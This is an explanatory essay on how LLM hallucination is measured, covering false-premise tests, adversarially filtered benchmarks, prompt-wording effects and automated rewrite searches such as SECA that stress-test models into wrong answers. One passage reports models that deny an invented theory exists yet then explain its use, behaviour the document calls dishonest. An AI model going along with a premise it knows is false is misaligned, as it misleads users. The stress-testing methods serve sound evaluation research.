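
Some questions have premises that contradict common knowledge. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) introduced FalseQA, a dataset of 2,365 such questions written by people, including one that asks how many eyes the sun has. The language models of the time often answered these questions as if they made sense, although they had the knowledge to reject them. Training on as few as 256 examples taught models to tell these questions from ordinary ones. Each question in FalseQA also has a corrected version with a true premise, which helps detect models that have merely learned to object whether or not the premise is false.

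Other premises contradict an obscure fact. If someone asks why a minor footballer left a club he never played for, the wording doesn't reveal the mistake. The model has to know the player's career to notice it, so these questions are difficult for the same reasons as other questions about little-known subjects. A model that knows nothing about the player can still abstain, but it can't correct the user.

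Premises can also be out of date. A question that calls Tokyo the host of the latest Summer Olympics had a true premise until the Paris games of 2024. Bang and colleagues discuss a model that still names Tokyo because its training data ends in September 2023. They don't count this answer as a hallucination, because it matches the training data, though it is wrong. A model may also reject a true premise by telling a user that an event hasn't happened when it took place after the training data ends. Web search should help with both errors. FreshQA, a benchmark of questions whose answers change over time, also includes questions with false premises.

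These distinctions matter when comparing failure rates. It would be alarming if a current model failed 10% of questions about the sun's eyes, but 10% would be a very good result on questions about footballers' careers.

### One question, three outcomes

Suppose a user asks why Einstein won his second Nobel Prize. He won only one, the 1921 physics prize, mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect.

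If a user asks what Einstein's second Nobel Prize was for, a model can correct the premise by saying that he won only one and what it was for. It can also leave the premise uncorrected and write that Einstein received the Nobel Prize for his work on the photoelectric effect. This is true, but the user may now think that work earned him the second prize. Or the model can build on the premise and write that the second prize, in 1935, recognised the theory of relativity. This answer contains at least three false claims: that there was a second prize, that he received it in 1935, and that it was for relativity.

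Results can change greatly depending on whether an answer that neither corrects a false premise nor builds on it counts as a failure. Suppose a model corrects the premise in 60 of 100 answers, avoids it in 25 and builds on it in 15. Counting only false statements gives a hallucination rate of 15%, while requiring a correction gives a failure rate of 40%. Both figures are useful, since up to 40 of the answers leave the user misinformed, but only the 15% is comparable with hallucination rates from ordinary questions.

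A fourth possibility is that the model abstains. If it replies that it doesn't know why Einstein won a second prize, it has given no reason but has still accepted that the prize exists. A grader that only looks for an admission of ignorance would pass this answer, so graders need an explicit rule for it.

### Results on false premises

AbstentionBench (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether models recognise unanswerable questions. Its 20 datasets include questions with false premises, missing details, unknown answers and outdated information. In its tests, training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. A model that reasons step by step may be more likely to reach an answer, even when the question has none.

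OpenAI ran AbstentionBench on its own reasoning models. Recall, which measures how often a model abstains when it should, was 0.44 for o3 and 0.53 for gpt-5-thinking. Although gpt-5-thinking handled nearly all the missing images correctly, it tried to answer almost half of the questions it should have declined here. Recall also needs to be compared with how often the model abstains on answerable questions, because a model that always abstained would score 1. OpenAI reports no figure for false premises alone.

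Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Communications Medicine*, tested six models on 300 simulated patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. They counted a hallucination when a model elaborated on the invented detail. Rates ranged from 50% to 82%, depending on the model and settings. Adding an instruction designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and lowered the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%.

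These models are now old, and every case contained a planted detail, so the percentages don't show how often chatbots mislead doctors. The effect of the instruction is the more lasting finding. The instruction cut GPT-4o's rate by more than half without adding medical knowledge, which suggests that the model could often have recognised the invented detail but treated the case notes as correct. That is usually reasonable in a hospital, where most of the notes are accurate.

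Anthropic's own test tries to distinguish ignorance from going along with the user. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic invented concepts, theories and pieces of research, then asked about each one directly (whether it exists) and indirectly (how people typically apply it). If a model denies that a theory exists when asked directly but then explains how to use it, ignorance can't be the reason, and Anthropic calls this behavior dishonest.

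*Honesty & Hallucinations* reports honesty rates from the charts in that card of 80.0% for Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test much harder because models were doing too well on the previous version. An unchanged model would have scored lower on the new questions, so these figures can't be compared with older ones.

In June, Anthropic defined the score as the share of premises that a model rejects both times. A model therefore fails whether it accepts an invented theory both times or only once. The 20% of premises on which Mythos Preview failed may include ordinary hallucinations as well as cases where the model went along with a premise it rejected the other time. Publishing separate figures for the two would show which is more common, and so whether the model lacks knowledge or is too agreeable.

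A model's ranking on questions with false premises depends on which kind of false premise the tester chooses. Opus 4.8 did best in the June test, followed by Mythos 5, with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 behind them. In a second version of the test, the user proposes a wrong answer to a science or mathematics problem and sometimes presses the model to accept it. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were about level on this version and ahead of all the Opus models. The order probably changed because rejecting an invented theory mostly takes scepticism, while giving the right answer to a hard problem also requires solving it.

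Anthropic also tests false premises that the model can check for itself. The user gives the model a command for unfamiliar software, supposedly from a colleague, that contains a subtle mistake. Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first, while Mythos 5 was more likely to run the command and correct itself afterwards. By July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 scored close to the maximum. This test is closer to how people now use models for programming than a question about an invented theory is. The problem is also easier for developers to solve, because the model only has to check the command before running it.

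The June figures are Anthropic's latest on invented premises in this series of cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 has no section on false premises, and neither do the cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

### Fair questions or traps

Critics can reasonably call such questions unfair. Hardly anyone will ever ask a chatbot about *Penapis lusitanica*. In ordinary conversation, a question also implies that the person asking has some reason to believe its premise, and a cooperative listener goes along with it. People fall for false premises too. In *From Words to Meaning*, Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most people answered two, although they knew the ark was Noah's.

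The defence of such questions is that real users hold false beliefs and mistype names. NewsGuard justifies its leading prompts in the same way. A patient who misremembers what a doctor said, or a student who has confused two historical figures, will ask a false-premise question in good faith. These users are also the least able to notice a wrong answer. That humans make similar errors is a weak excuse for a model, since people consult models partly to catch their own mistakes.

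The argument from mistyped names supports existing tests less than it seems to, however. If someone misspells the name of a medicine, a good answer identifies the medicine they probably meant, states that assumption and answers the question. HalluLens's names are mixtures of real ones, so there is usually no single intended name, and the only good answer is to object. A test for misspellings would need names one or two letters away from real ones, and a grader that rewarded a correct guess. A model that always refused would do badly on that test, even though it would score well on NonExistentRefusal.

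Both sides have a point because they are discussing different quantities. Questions about invented species are a fair test of whether a model can detect when it lacks information, but the resulting rate doesn't estimate how often users encounter hallucinations.

### How much weight they deserve

*CREPE*, by Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), provides the best evidence on how often people ask false-premise questions. They took 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things, and found that 25% contained a false premise. Nobody had written these questions to trick a model. The researchers used the most popular reply to each question to help identify false premises, so they may have missed some that the forum's readers also overlooked.

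A quarter is surprisingly large, but it applies to one kind of question. People on that forum mostly ask why or how something happens, which assumes that it does. Asking a chatbot for the capital of Australia assumes much less, and asking for help with an email may assume nothing that could be false.

Combining two of the available figures gives a rough estimate for chatbots. In the sample of WildChat conversations, 6.3% of opening prompts asked for factual information. If a quarter of those had a false premise, such questions would make up about 1.6% of opening prompts. The true share could be lower, because many factual questions are simple lookups. But other requests can have false premises too, as when a programmer asks how to use a function that doesn't exist, and counting those could make the share higher. Anything from well under 1% to a few percent seems plausible.

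If 1.6% of prompts have false premises and a model fails on 20% of them, those failures would add about 0.3 percentage points to its overall error rate. At a 60% failure rate, they would add about 0.9 points. By comparison, 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses to production prompts contained a major error. For estimating typical use, a test in which half of the questions have false premises would give those questions about 30 times too much weight.

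A tester who samples real traffic at random shouldn't add these questions separately, because the sample already includes users' false premises. The tester needs a separate weight for them only when combining results from individual strata into an estimate. Uncertainty about their share of traffic can then affect rankings. In the invented comparison of models A and B, A had the lower rate on traffic as long as false premises stayed below about 3% of prompts, and the available evidence can't rule out a higher share.

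The weight should be much higher for some products. If a service that explains science to the public receives questions like those in CREPE, a 20% failure rate on false premises would add 5 points to its overall error rate.

There is no comparable measurement for fictitious entities. If one prompt in 1,000 named something that didn't exist, and the model accepted 42% of those names as real, as GPT-4o did on average in HalluLens, these prompts would add only 0.04 percentage points to the overall hallucination rate. A company could measure the actual share by sampling prompts that contain a name its search tool can't match, then having people sort the names into misspellings, obscure things and things that don't exist. For a pharmacy's chatbot, even a very small share might justify a separate test, because a confident description of a medicine that doesn't exist could do far more harm than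 a wrong date in a biography.

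## Question sets selected because models failed them

Testers who write questions about obscure or invented subjects are guessing at what will be difficult for models. Adversarial filtering, which produced HaluEval-Wild, avoids this guesswork by keeping only the questions a reference model gets wrong. Several widely quoted hallucination rates come from question sets built this way.

### Why builders keep hard questions

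A question that every model answers correctly can't show which model is better. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the leading models all get the same 950 right. Only the other 50 can separate them, and a model that does 10 percentage points better on those 50 gains half a percentage point overall. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA because they judged that, by 2024, older quiz benchmarks such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions had become too easy for the models of the time.

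An early filtered set, *TruthfulQA* (2021), tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions. Its builders filtered 437 of the questions against the largest version of GPT-3, added 380 unfiltered ones, and published separate results for the two groups. SimpleQA has no unfiltered group for comparison. The TruthfulQA filter used GPT-3 with one particular prompt. GPT-3 was the most truthful model in the study when given a different prompt, labelled "helpful", so the questions a filter selects may depend on the prompt as well as the model.

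SimpleQA's writers could keep a question only if at least one of four model answers was wrong. For most of the project, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, Wei and colleagues replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier, and so more informative about small models. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, got 60.8% of the finished set wrong, compared with 40% for the newer gpt-5-thinking.

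*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, removing duplicates and incorrect answer keys, balancing the topics and reconciling conflicting sources. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score at the time, an F1 of 55.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Gemini got about 44% of the questions wrong if it attempted all of them, and fewer if it declined some.

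A question set based on users' interests can still become unrepresentative when it is filtered for difficulty. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set called FACTS Parametric, which started with questions that many users had shown interest in and kept only those that were difficult for models. The remaining questions may still cover subjects people ask about, but the error rate on them no longer represents the error rate on users' questions in general.

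In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) automated much of this work. Their team at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A system based on GPT-5 wrote questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were too easy, ambiguous or similar to others. The team also tried each question on models from many companies to make sure the final set was difficult. To answer one question, a model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models have no web access and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. At launch, no model got more than 39% right.

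By October 2026 some of these questions had also become too easy. Artificial Analysis removed them, corrected others, added new ones and released the resulting set of 3,000 questions as version 1.1. Most models' scores fell, although the models hadn't changed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads, answering 79% correctly, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

*HalluHard* (2026) is difficult at least partly because of its subjects and format. It has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding, each followed by further turns of conversation, so early mistakes can carry over into later answers. A claim counts as a hallucination if either its reference or its content fails a check. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. The questions resemble real conversations more than SimpleQA's do, but the subjects were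 chosen to be demanding, so these rates don't estimate how often models hallucinate in ordinary use either.

### How filtering raises the rate

In a hypothetical example, a model has a 5% chance of error on each of 9,000 questions and a 60% chance on each of another 1,000. Its true error rate across the pool of 10,000 is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%, or 10.5%.

The builder asks the model each question four times and keeps those it gets wrong at least once. An easy question survives with probability $1 - 0.95^4$, about 18.5%, and a hard one with probability $1 - 0.4^4$, about 97.4%. That leaves about 1,669 easy questions and 974 hard ones. Hard questions now make up 37% of the set instead of 10%, and the model's expected error rate on new answers is

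$$\frac{1669 \times 0.05 + 974 \times 0.60}{1669 + 974} \approx 25\%$$

The model hasn't changed, but its measured rate is about 2.4 times as high. The size of the increase depends on the rule:

| Questions the builder keeps | Share of pool kept | Error rate on new answers |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 10.5% |
| Wrong at least once in ten tries | 46% | 17% |
| Wrong at least once in four tries | 26% | 25% |
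| Wrong on a single try | 10.5% | 36% |
| Wrong on all four tries | 1.3% | 60% |

The "at least once" rule becomes less selective with more tries, because even an easy question will eventually produce an error. SimpleQA's rule looks like the one in the third row, but the four answers often came from different models, so the example can't be used to correct SimpleQA's rates.

The inflation is worse if the builder scores the model on the same answers used for filtering. The model got 10.5% of the original questions wrong, and all of those are among the 26.4% that survived, so its error rate on the surviving questions is about 40%. If the builder asks the surviving questions again, the rate is 25%. It falls by more than a third only because some of the original errors were due to chance.

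A builder who keeps the discarded answers can avoid this confusion by also publishing the error rate for the whole pool, which is 10.5% here. That rate still doesn't apply to real traffic, because people who write questions for a difficult test usually start with difficult ones.

Filtering also raises the share of faulty questions. If an answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer appears to fail, and the filter keeps the question. If 1% of the questions in the pool had wrong keys and the filter kept all of them, they would make up almost 4% of the filtered set.

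SimpleQA requires two people to agree on each answer, which helps to prevent this, and a third person's answers later matched the key on 94.4% of a sample of 1,000 questions. Some of the remaining faults were hard to foresee, such as a question about the year in which an exhibition in Canada displayed John Lennon's painted Rolls-Royce, when there were two such years. The estimated 3% of faulty questions matters little when models get 40% wrong, but it would account for much of the measured error in a model that got only 5% wrong.

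### Bias against the reference model

Different questions are hard for different models, so filtering questions against one model can make it look less accurate than another model with the same true error rate. Suppose a second model also has a true error rate of 10.5% on the invented pool, but only half of its hard questions are the same as the first model's. On the set filtered against the first model, the expected error rate is 25% for the first model and about 17% for the second, because the filter kept nearly all of the first model's hard questions and discarded most of those that are hard only for the second. Question sets built from conversations that users flagged as containing errors can have the same bias.

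Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models and four tests of reading and common-sense reasoning. They used each model in turn as the adversary. They trained simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the questions, removed the questions that enough classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few were left to remove. Then they scored all 18 models on the remaining questions.

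On one of the tests, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After the questions were filtered with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. When the adversary used the same underlying model as the model being tested, the tested model nearly always fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

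The order of the other models also depended on which adversary Phang and colleagues used. This was partly due to chance. With strong adversaries, scores on the two sentence tests fell between about 35% and 45%, so a few questions could move a model several places. People also agreed least about the right answers to the surviving questions, some of which may have been ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

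Phang and colleagues found a similar bias in ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool a particular model. That model was RoBERTa-large in two of the three rounds, where it scored well below chance while most other models scored near chance.

These experiments used small models that choose between fixed answers, so the bias may differ in size for hallucinations in current chatbots. Its direction should be the same, because the bias requires only that models have partly different weaknesses.

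Wei and colleagues looked for this kind of bias by testing Anthropic's models, which weren't used to select SimpleQA's questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, so the set was hard for another company's models too. But these scores don't show whether the filter hurt OpenAI's models more. On the questions each model attempted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 44.5% of the time and GPT-4o 38.0%. The filter could have caused that difference, but it could also have arisen because Claude declined 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%.

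SimpleQA Verified draws its questions from SimpleQA, so they passed the same filter. Haas and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed GPT-5 on it. If GPT-5 shares some of GPT-4's knowledge gaps, part of Gemini's lead may come from how OpenAI chose the questions.

Using several reference models to select questions reduces the penalty for any one of them. *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models on simulated worlds whose facts are fully known, has a hard subset of 12 settings in which at least five models hallucinated at least 20% of the time. The seven best models on this subset had average hallucination rates between 15.5% and 20.0%, with the older o3 slightly ahead of GPT-5.5, but these scores are too close for the ranking to mean much. A set filtered against many models also exaggerates the weaknesses they share, so it may make a new model that is unlike all of them look better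 than it is.

GPT-5 also wrote the AA-Omniscience questions. Jackson and colleagues point out that the wording may suit models in the GPT-5 family, which would counteract the filter. GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy at launch, so its score doesn't seem to have suffered badly, but that result can't show whether the two effects cancelled out.

### Tracking progress on filtered questions

A question set with an inflated error rate can still track progress, since every model gets the same questions. Phang and colleagues' results partly support this. On the sets that people wrote to fool a model, stronger models generally still did better than weaker ones. The same was true of two of the four filtered tests, although the exact order varied. On SimpleQA, the fall in wrong answers from GPT-4o to gpt-5-thinking is too large to dismiss as noise.

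The comparison is least reliable when its baseline is the model used to filter the questions. In the invented example, that model appears to improve from 40% to 25% only because it is asked the questions again. A new model would have the same advantage over the old one. It is safer to compare two models that were not used to select the questions.

Progress is also hard to follow when a benchmark's builder replaces questions. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly on version 1 of AA-Omniscience, and Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly on version 1.1. Fable 5.2 is probably better, since most models scored lower on the new version, but the 12-point difference doesn't measure how much better. Artificial Analysis, which builds the benchmark, warns against comparing scores from the two versions.

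The size of an improvement on these question sets also does not show how much a model has improved in ordinary use. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, errors fell far more on production prompts than on SimpleQA.

### When the denominator selects the questions

A scoring formula can also act as a filter, even when every model receives the same questions. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience as

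$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

where $i$ is the number of incorrect answers, $p$ the number of partially correct ones and $a$ the number of abstentions. The formula leaves out correct answers. It therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Version 1.1 uses the same definition.

Leaving out the correct answers removes a different set of questions for each model. A model that knows a lot is scored only on the few questions it couldn't answer, while one that knows little is scored on nearly all of them. To find the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, multiply its hallucination rate by the share it didn't answer correctly. The last column of this table does so for five models on version 1, using figures from Jackson and colleagues for the first three and from Artificial Analysis (2026) for the other two:

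| Model | Correct answers | Published hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24 |

Fable 5.1's published hallucination rate is almost three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's, yet the two models give nearly the same number of wrong answers. Fable 5.1 also gives more than four times as many correct answers.

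The share of questions that the current leader, Fable 5.2, answers wrongly can be calculated from its net score. On version 1, the net score was the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The published figures for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 confirm this, because the subtraction gives 43.4 for both and Artificial Analysis reported that their scores were level. Artificial Analysis describes the version 1.1 score in the same terms. Fable 5.2 has 79% correct answers and a net score of 67, so it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because that rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right. Only the 12% is comparable with SimpleQA's 40%, which also counts wrong answers among all the questions asked.

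The rate can also rise when a model learns something. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, for a rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 67%.

Conversely, a model can have a very low hallucination rate while knowing very little. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer nearly every question it didn't know. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and a net score of zero, enough to rank fourth out of 36 models at launch.

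The hallucination rate is still useful to someone building a system that searches the web whenever the model abstains. Such a system needs a model that abstains when it would otherwise answer wrongly, even if it abstains often. Someone using a model without search also needs to know how many answers were correct and how many were wrong.

### Headlines and sensible uses

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's model hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions. The figure comes from AA-Omniscience version 1.1, so it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Voss also reports that Carbon got at least 45% of the questions right, which means it answered at most about 2.3% of all the questions wrongly. The article compares the 4.2% with error rates for summarising documents, a different task with a different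 method of counting.

arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) carries the line that GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more" than the open model GLM-5.2, based on rates of 86% and 28%. The post explains the definition correctly further down, but the line would be true of wrong answers in general only if both models knew about the same amount. If GPT-5.5 had answered 60% correctly and GLM-5.2 only 25% (invented figures), they would have given 34 and 21 wrong answers per 100 questions, a ratio of 1.6.

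A post on Voronoi, a site for sharing charts, misreads Artificial Analysis' rates in a different way, saying that they show "what users encounter in real-world deployments". Few users turn off web search and ask a chatbot a stream of questions that only an expert could answer. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), said that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. This was true of the set's 6,000 difficult questions, but it could mislead readers who don't know how the questions were chosen, because it would be false of ordinary factual questions if models get most of those right.

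Filtered sets are most useful for comparing models that weren't used in the filtering, when every model answers the same version of the questions and abstentions are reported separately. They can also show developers which subjects need work. Buyers can learn more from results by subject than from the overall ranking. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best AA-Omniscience score in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. A law firm could use current law results to choose two or three models to test on its own prompts.

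## Rewording questions and searching for the worst answer

Filtering changes which questions a model has to answer. A tester can also keep the question and change only its wording or the instructions that come with it. Some of these changes happen constantly in ordinary use, while others are found only through a long automated search.

### Confident users and brief answers

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Giskard, measured how a user's tone affects whether a model corrects a false claim. The researchers collected misconceptions, conspiracy theories and urban legends, mostly from Wikipedia, and put them to 17 models in English, French and Spanish. Unsure prompts began with phrases such as "I heard somewhere that", confident ones with "Did you know that" and very confident ones with "I firmly believe that". Three language models then voted on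 each answer, which counted as a success if it rejected the claim, expressed doubt or declined to discuss it.

Ten of the 17 models did significantly worse, by up to 15%, when the user sounded confident rather than unsure. None of the Claude or Llama models was among the ten, but each model received about 227 unsure prompts and 353 confident ones, too few to reliably detect a drop of 5 points.

In a second experiment, Le Jeune and colleagues changed the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. They wrote questions based on satirical articles and ironic posts. One asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party wins an election. No country had such a plan, but one model answered Italy and described a confidential agreement between the French president and the Italian prime minister. When the system prompt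 asked for a short answer, 11 of the 17 models became significantly worse at rejecting false premises like this one, by up to 20%.

Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, attributes this to the length of a good rebuttal. A model can name a country in one word, but needs more to point out the false assumption and explain it. This is plausible, although a rebuttal can be as short as "There is no such plan." The result also applies only to questions drawn from satire. On ordinary questions, asking for brevity might even reduce the number of false claims, because the answer would contain fewer claims.

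A confident tone had little effect on the three Claude models, but all three did worse when told to be brief. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern.

Giskard repeated the tests in December 2025 with newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that reasoning models were better than others at rejecting false claims that the user stated openly. They had no significant advantage on leading questions or subtle false premises, which resemble the leading prompts in NewsGuard's audits.

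### Facts that a model gets right only sometimes

A false claim in the prompt gives the model something to agree with. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested whether a change of wording can cause errors even when the prompt contains nothing false. They put questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions to three small open models, six times each, and kept the questions that a model answered correctly every time. Then they asked those questions again after one of four kinds of introduction:

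| Introduction | Errors on TriviaQA | Errors on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic requests and instructions | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Instructions to be truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| A persona, such as a hesitant user | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| A weak student who only needs to pass, with typos | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B, for example, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

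Wording may not explain every error, because the new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three. Simhi and colleagues counted any answer that differed from the reference as a hallucination. This seems to have had little effect, since only one of the 40 such answers they read was essentially correct.

The introduction designed to encourage poor work produced only slightly more errors than the realistic one, but different introductions caused errors on different questions. The researchers divided the number of questions a model got wrong under both of two introductions by the number it got wrong under either, and the results ranged from 0.29 to 0.47. If a model got 100 questions wrong under each of two introductions, only about 45 to 64 of those questions would be the same.

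### How an average stays stable while answers change

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, use the term prompt multiplicity for this pattern, in which a model's score stays almost the same under different prompts while its answers to individual questions change. They tested 16 open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, they changed only the order of the answer options. Llama2-13B-Chat answered 34.8% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.42 points between orderings, yet its choice changed on 60.5% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had nearly the same accuracy, 34.6%, but its choice changed on only 31.0%.

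An earlier abstract, *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation* (2025), describes more than half of the responses on benchmarks such as Med-HALT as switching between correct and incorrect. The full paper counts a question if any two prompts lead to different choices, even if both are wrong, so the share that switched between correct and incorrect may be smaller. Trying more prompts can raise this count but never lower it.

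Average accuracy can hide these changes. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions twice, with the options in a different order each time. It gets questions 1 to 35 right the first time and questions 16 to 50 right the second. Its accuracy is 35% both times, even though 15 answers changed from right to wrong and another 15 changed from wrong to right.

A stable average score is poor evidence of stable knowledge. A model that guessed at random among four options on 10,000 questions would score between about 24% and 26% nearly every time. Its standard deviation would be 0.43 percentage points, about the same as Llama2-13B-Chat's on Med-HALT.

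Ganesh and colleagues also counted the questions that a model answered both correctly and consistently, meaning that two randomly chosen prompts led to the same choice at least 80% of the time. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, accuracy was about 25% to 30%, but only 15% to 20% of answers were both correct and consistent. Errors on TruthfulQA were mostly consistent, as expected from a test of common misconceptions, while far more of the errors on Med-HALT changed with the prompt. Users can sometimes discover an error that changes with the prompt by rewording their question, but this doesn't reveal consistent errors because the model gives the same wrong answer again.

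Hallucinations became less common overall when the researchers let models retrieve Wikipedia text, but retrieval didn't remove the problem entirely. Differently worded prompts retrieved different documents, and some answers that had been consistently wrong became inconsistent. All 16 models are now old, and people rarely give chatbots multiple-choice questions, so current rates of switching could be quite different.

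### From the average wording to the worst

Let $W$ be a set of wordings that all ask the same thing, and let $e(w)$ be the model's chance of error on wording $w$. A tester can report either of two quantities for the question:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} e(w), \qquad \text{worst} = \max_{w \in W} e(w)$$

In the example with two orders, the average error rate is 65%. But the model gets only 20 of the 100 questions right both times, so the error rate is 80% if a question counts as wrong when either answer is wrong. As a tester adds more wordings, the average error rate levels off, while the worst-case rate can only stay the same or rise.

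Nobody can try every wording of a question, so researchers have automated the search. A search without limits mostly finds prompts of no practical interest. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds: gibberish that no user would type, orders to answer falsely, and questions changed so that a different answer is correct, such as asking for $p$ in 24 = 3p instead of 24 = 2p. The paper's method searches for natural rewrites that keep the meaning, such as "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?"

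They started with 347 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of school and university subjects, on which all seven of their target models favoured the right option. The search then repeated four steps:

1. One language model proposes several rewrites of the current question.
2. The program keeps those that make the target model more likely to choose a particular wrong option.
3. A stronger language model checks that each remaining rewrite has the same meaning and the same correct answer as the original, with nothing important added or left out.
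4. The program keeps the three most effective wordings and starts again from them, for up to 30 rounds.

An attack succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and also gave a false or unfaithful explanation for it. In a subset of the questions, up to 30 tries with the original wording succeeded at least once on 10% of questions for Qwen-2.5-7B and 64% for Llama-3-8B. With the rewrites, these rates rose to 37% and 81%. Successful rewrites tended to be longer than the originals and use a wider vocabulary.

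The checker found no errors of meaning in the rewrites, but two annotators who reviewed a sample of its decisions rejected 23% and 32% of the rewrites it had approved. Some of the successes may therefore come from questions whose meaning had changed. The prompts required models to pick an option before explaining it, and the study did not cover models that reason first.

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, adapted this search and several others to questions about a supplied document. With SECA's search, they found a successful rewrite for 24% of the general-topic questions that GPT-5-mini had first answered correctly. On FaithEval, whose documents contain deliberate falsehoods, the figure was 70%. A model passes FaithEval by repeating what the document says, so one that gives the true answer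 instead counts as hallucinating. Sharma and colleagues also counted some abstentions as failures. About 23% of the successful attacks on models accessed through an API involved a refusal, a hedge or a complaint about missing information. The success rates therefore don't measure how often the models made false statements.

Investigator agents are language models that search more freely for prompts that draw a chosen behaviour out of another model. Liang and colleagues object that these prompts often drift away from the original question, so a different answer is not necessarily a hallucination. They left these agents out of their comparison, so they give no success rate to compare with SECA's. A freer search can still reveal problems that no rewrite of an existing question would, but someone has to check each false answer against its prompt.

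### Falsehoods on request

A model that obeys an order to answer falsely has done what the user asked, as with NewsGuard's malign prompts. *HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) separates such induced hallucinations from spontaneous ones. For the spontaneous part, five models continued conversations in which people were looking for information, using facts supplied with each conversation. GPT-4 labelled 21,706 of the 91,785 replies (23.6%) as hallucinated. For the induced part, the researchers told GPT-4 to write 36,714 hallucinated replies.

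The full dataset also includes 18,357 replies known to be sound, so 39.8% of its 146,856 replies are hallucinated. That percentage depends on how many false replies the researchers chose to induce. The dataset was built to train and test hallucination detectors, and induced replies are useful for that, but only the 23.6% figure measures how often models hallucinated without being induced to. That figure covers only models from 2023 and one collection of conversations.

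### The number of attempts

If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, a tester who tries 10 times has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. With 100 attempts the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. Comparisons between models can therefore be misleading if testers make different numbers of attempts. If one model fails 1% of the time and gets 10 attempts per question, testers will find failures on about 10% of questions. If another fails 0.1% of the time and gets 2,000 attempts, they will find failures on about 86%, even though it fails a tenth as often per attempt.

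Results from Liang and colleagues show the same dependence in practice. These are the shares of questions with at least one successful attack, averaged over 16 subjects:

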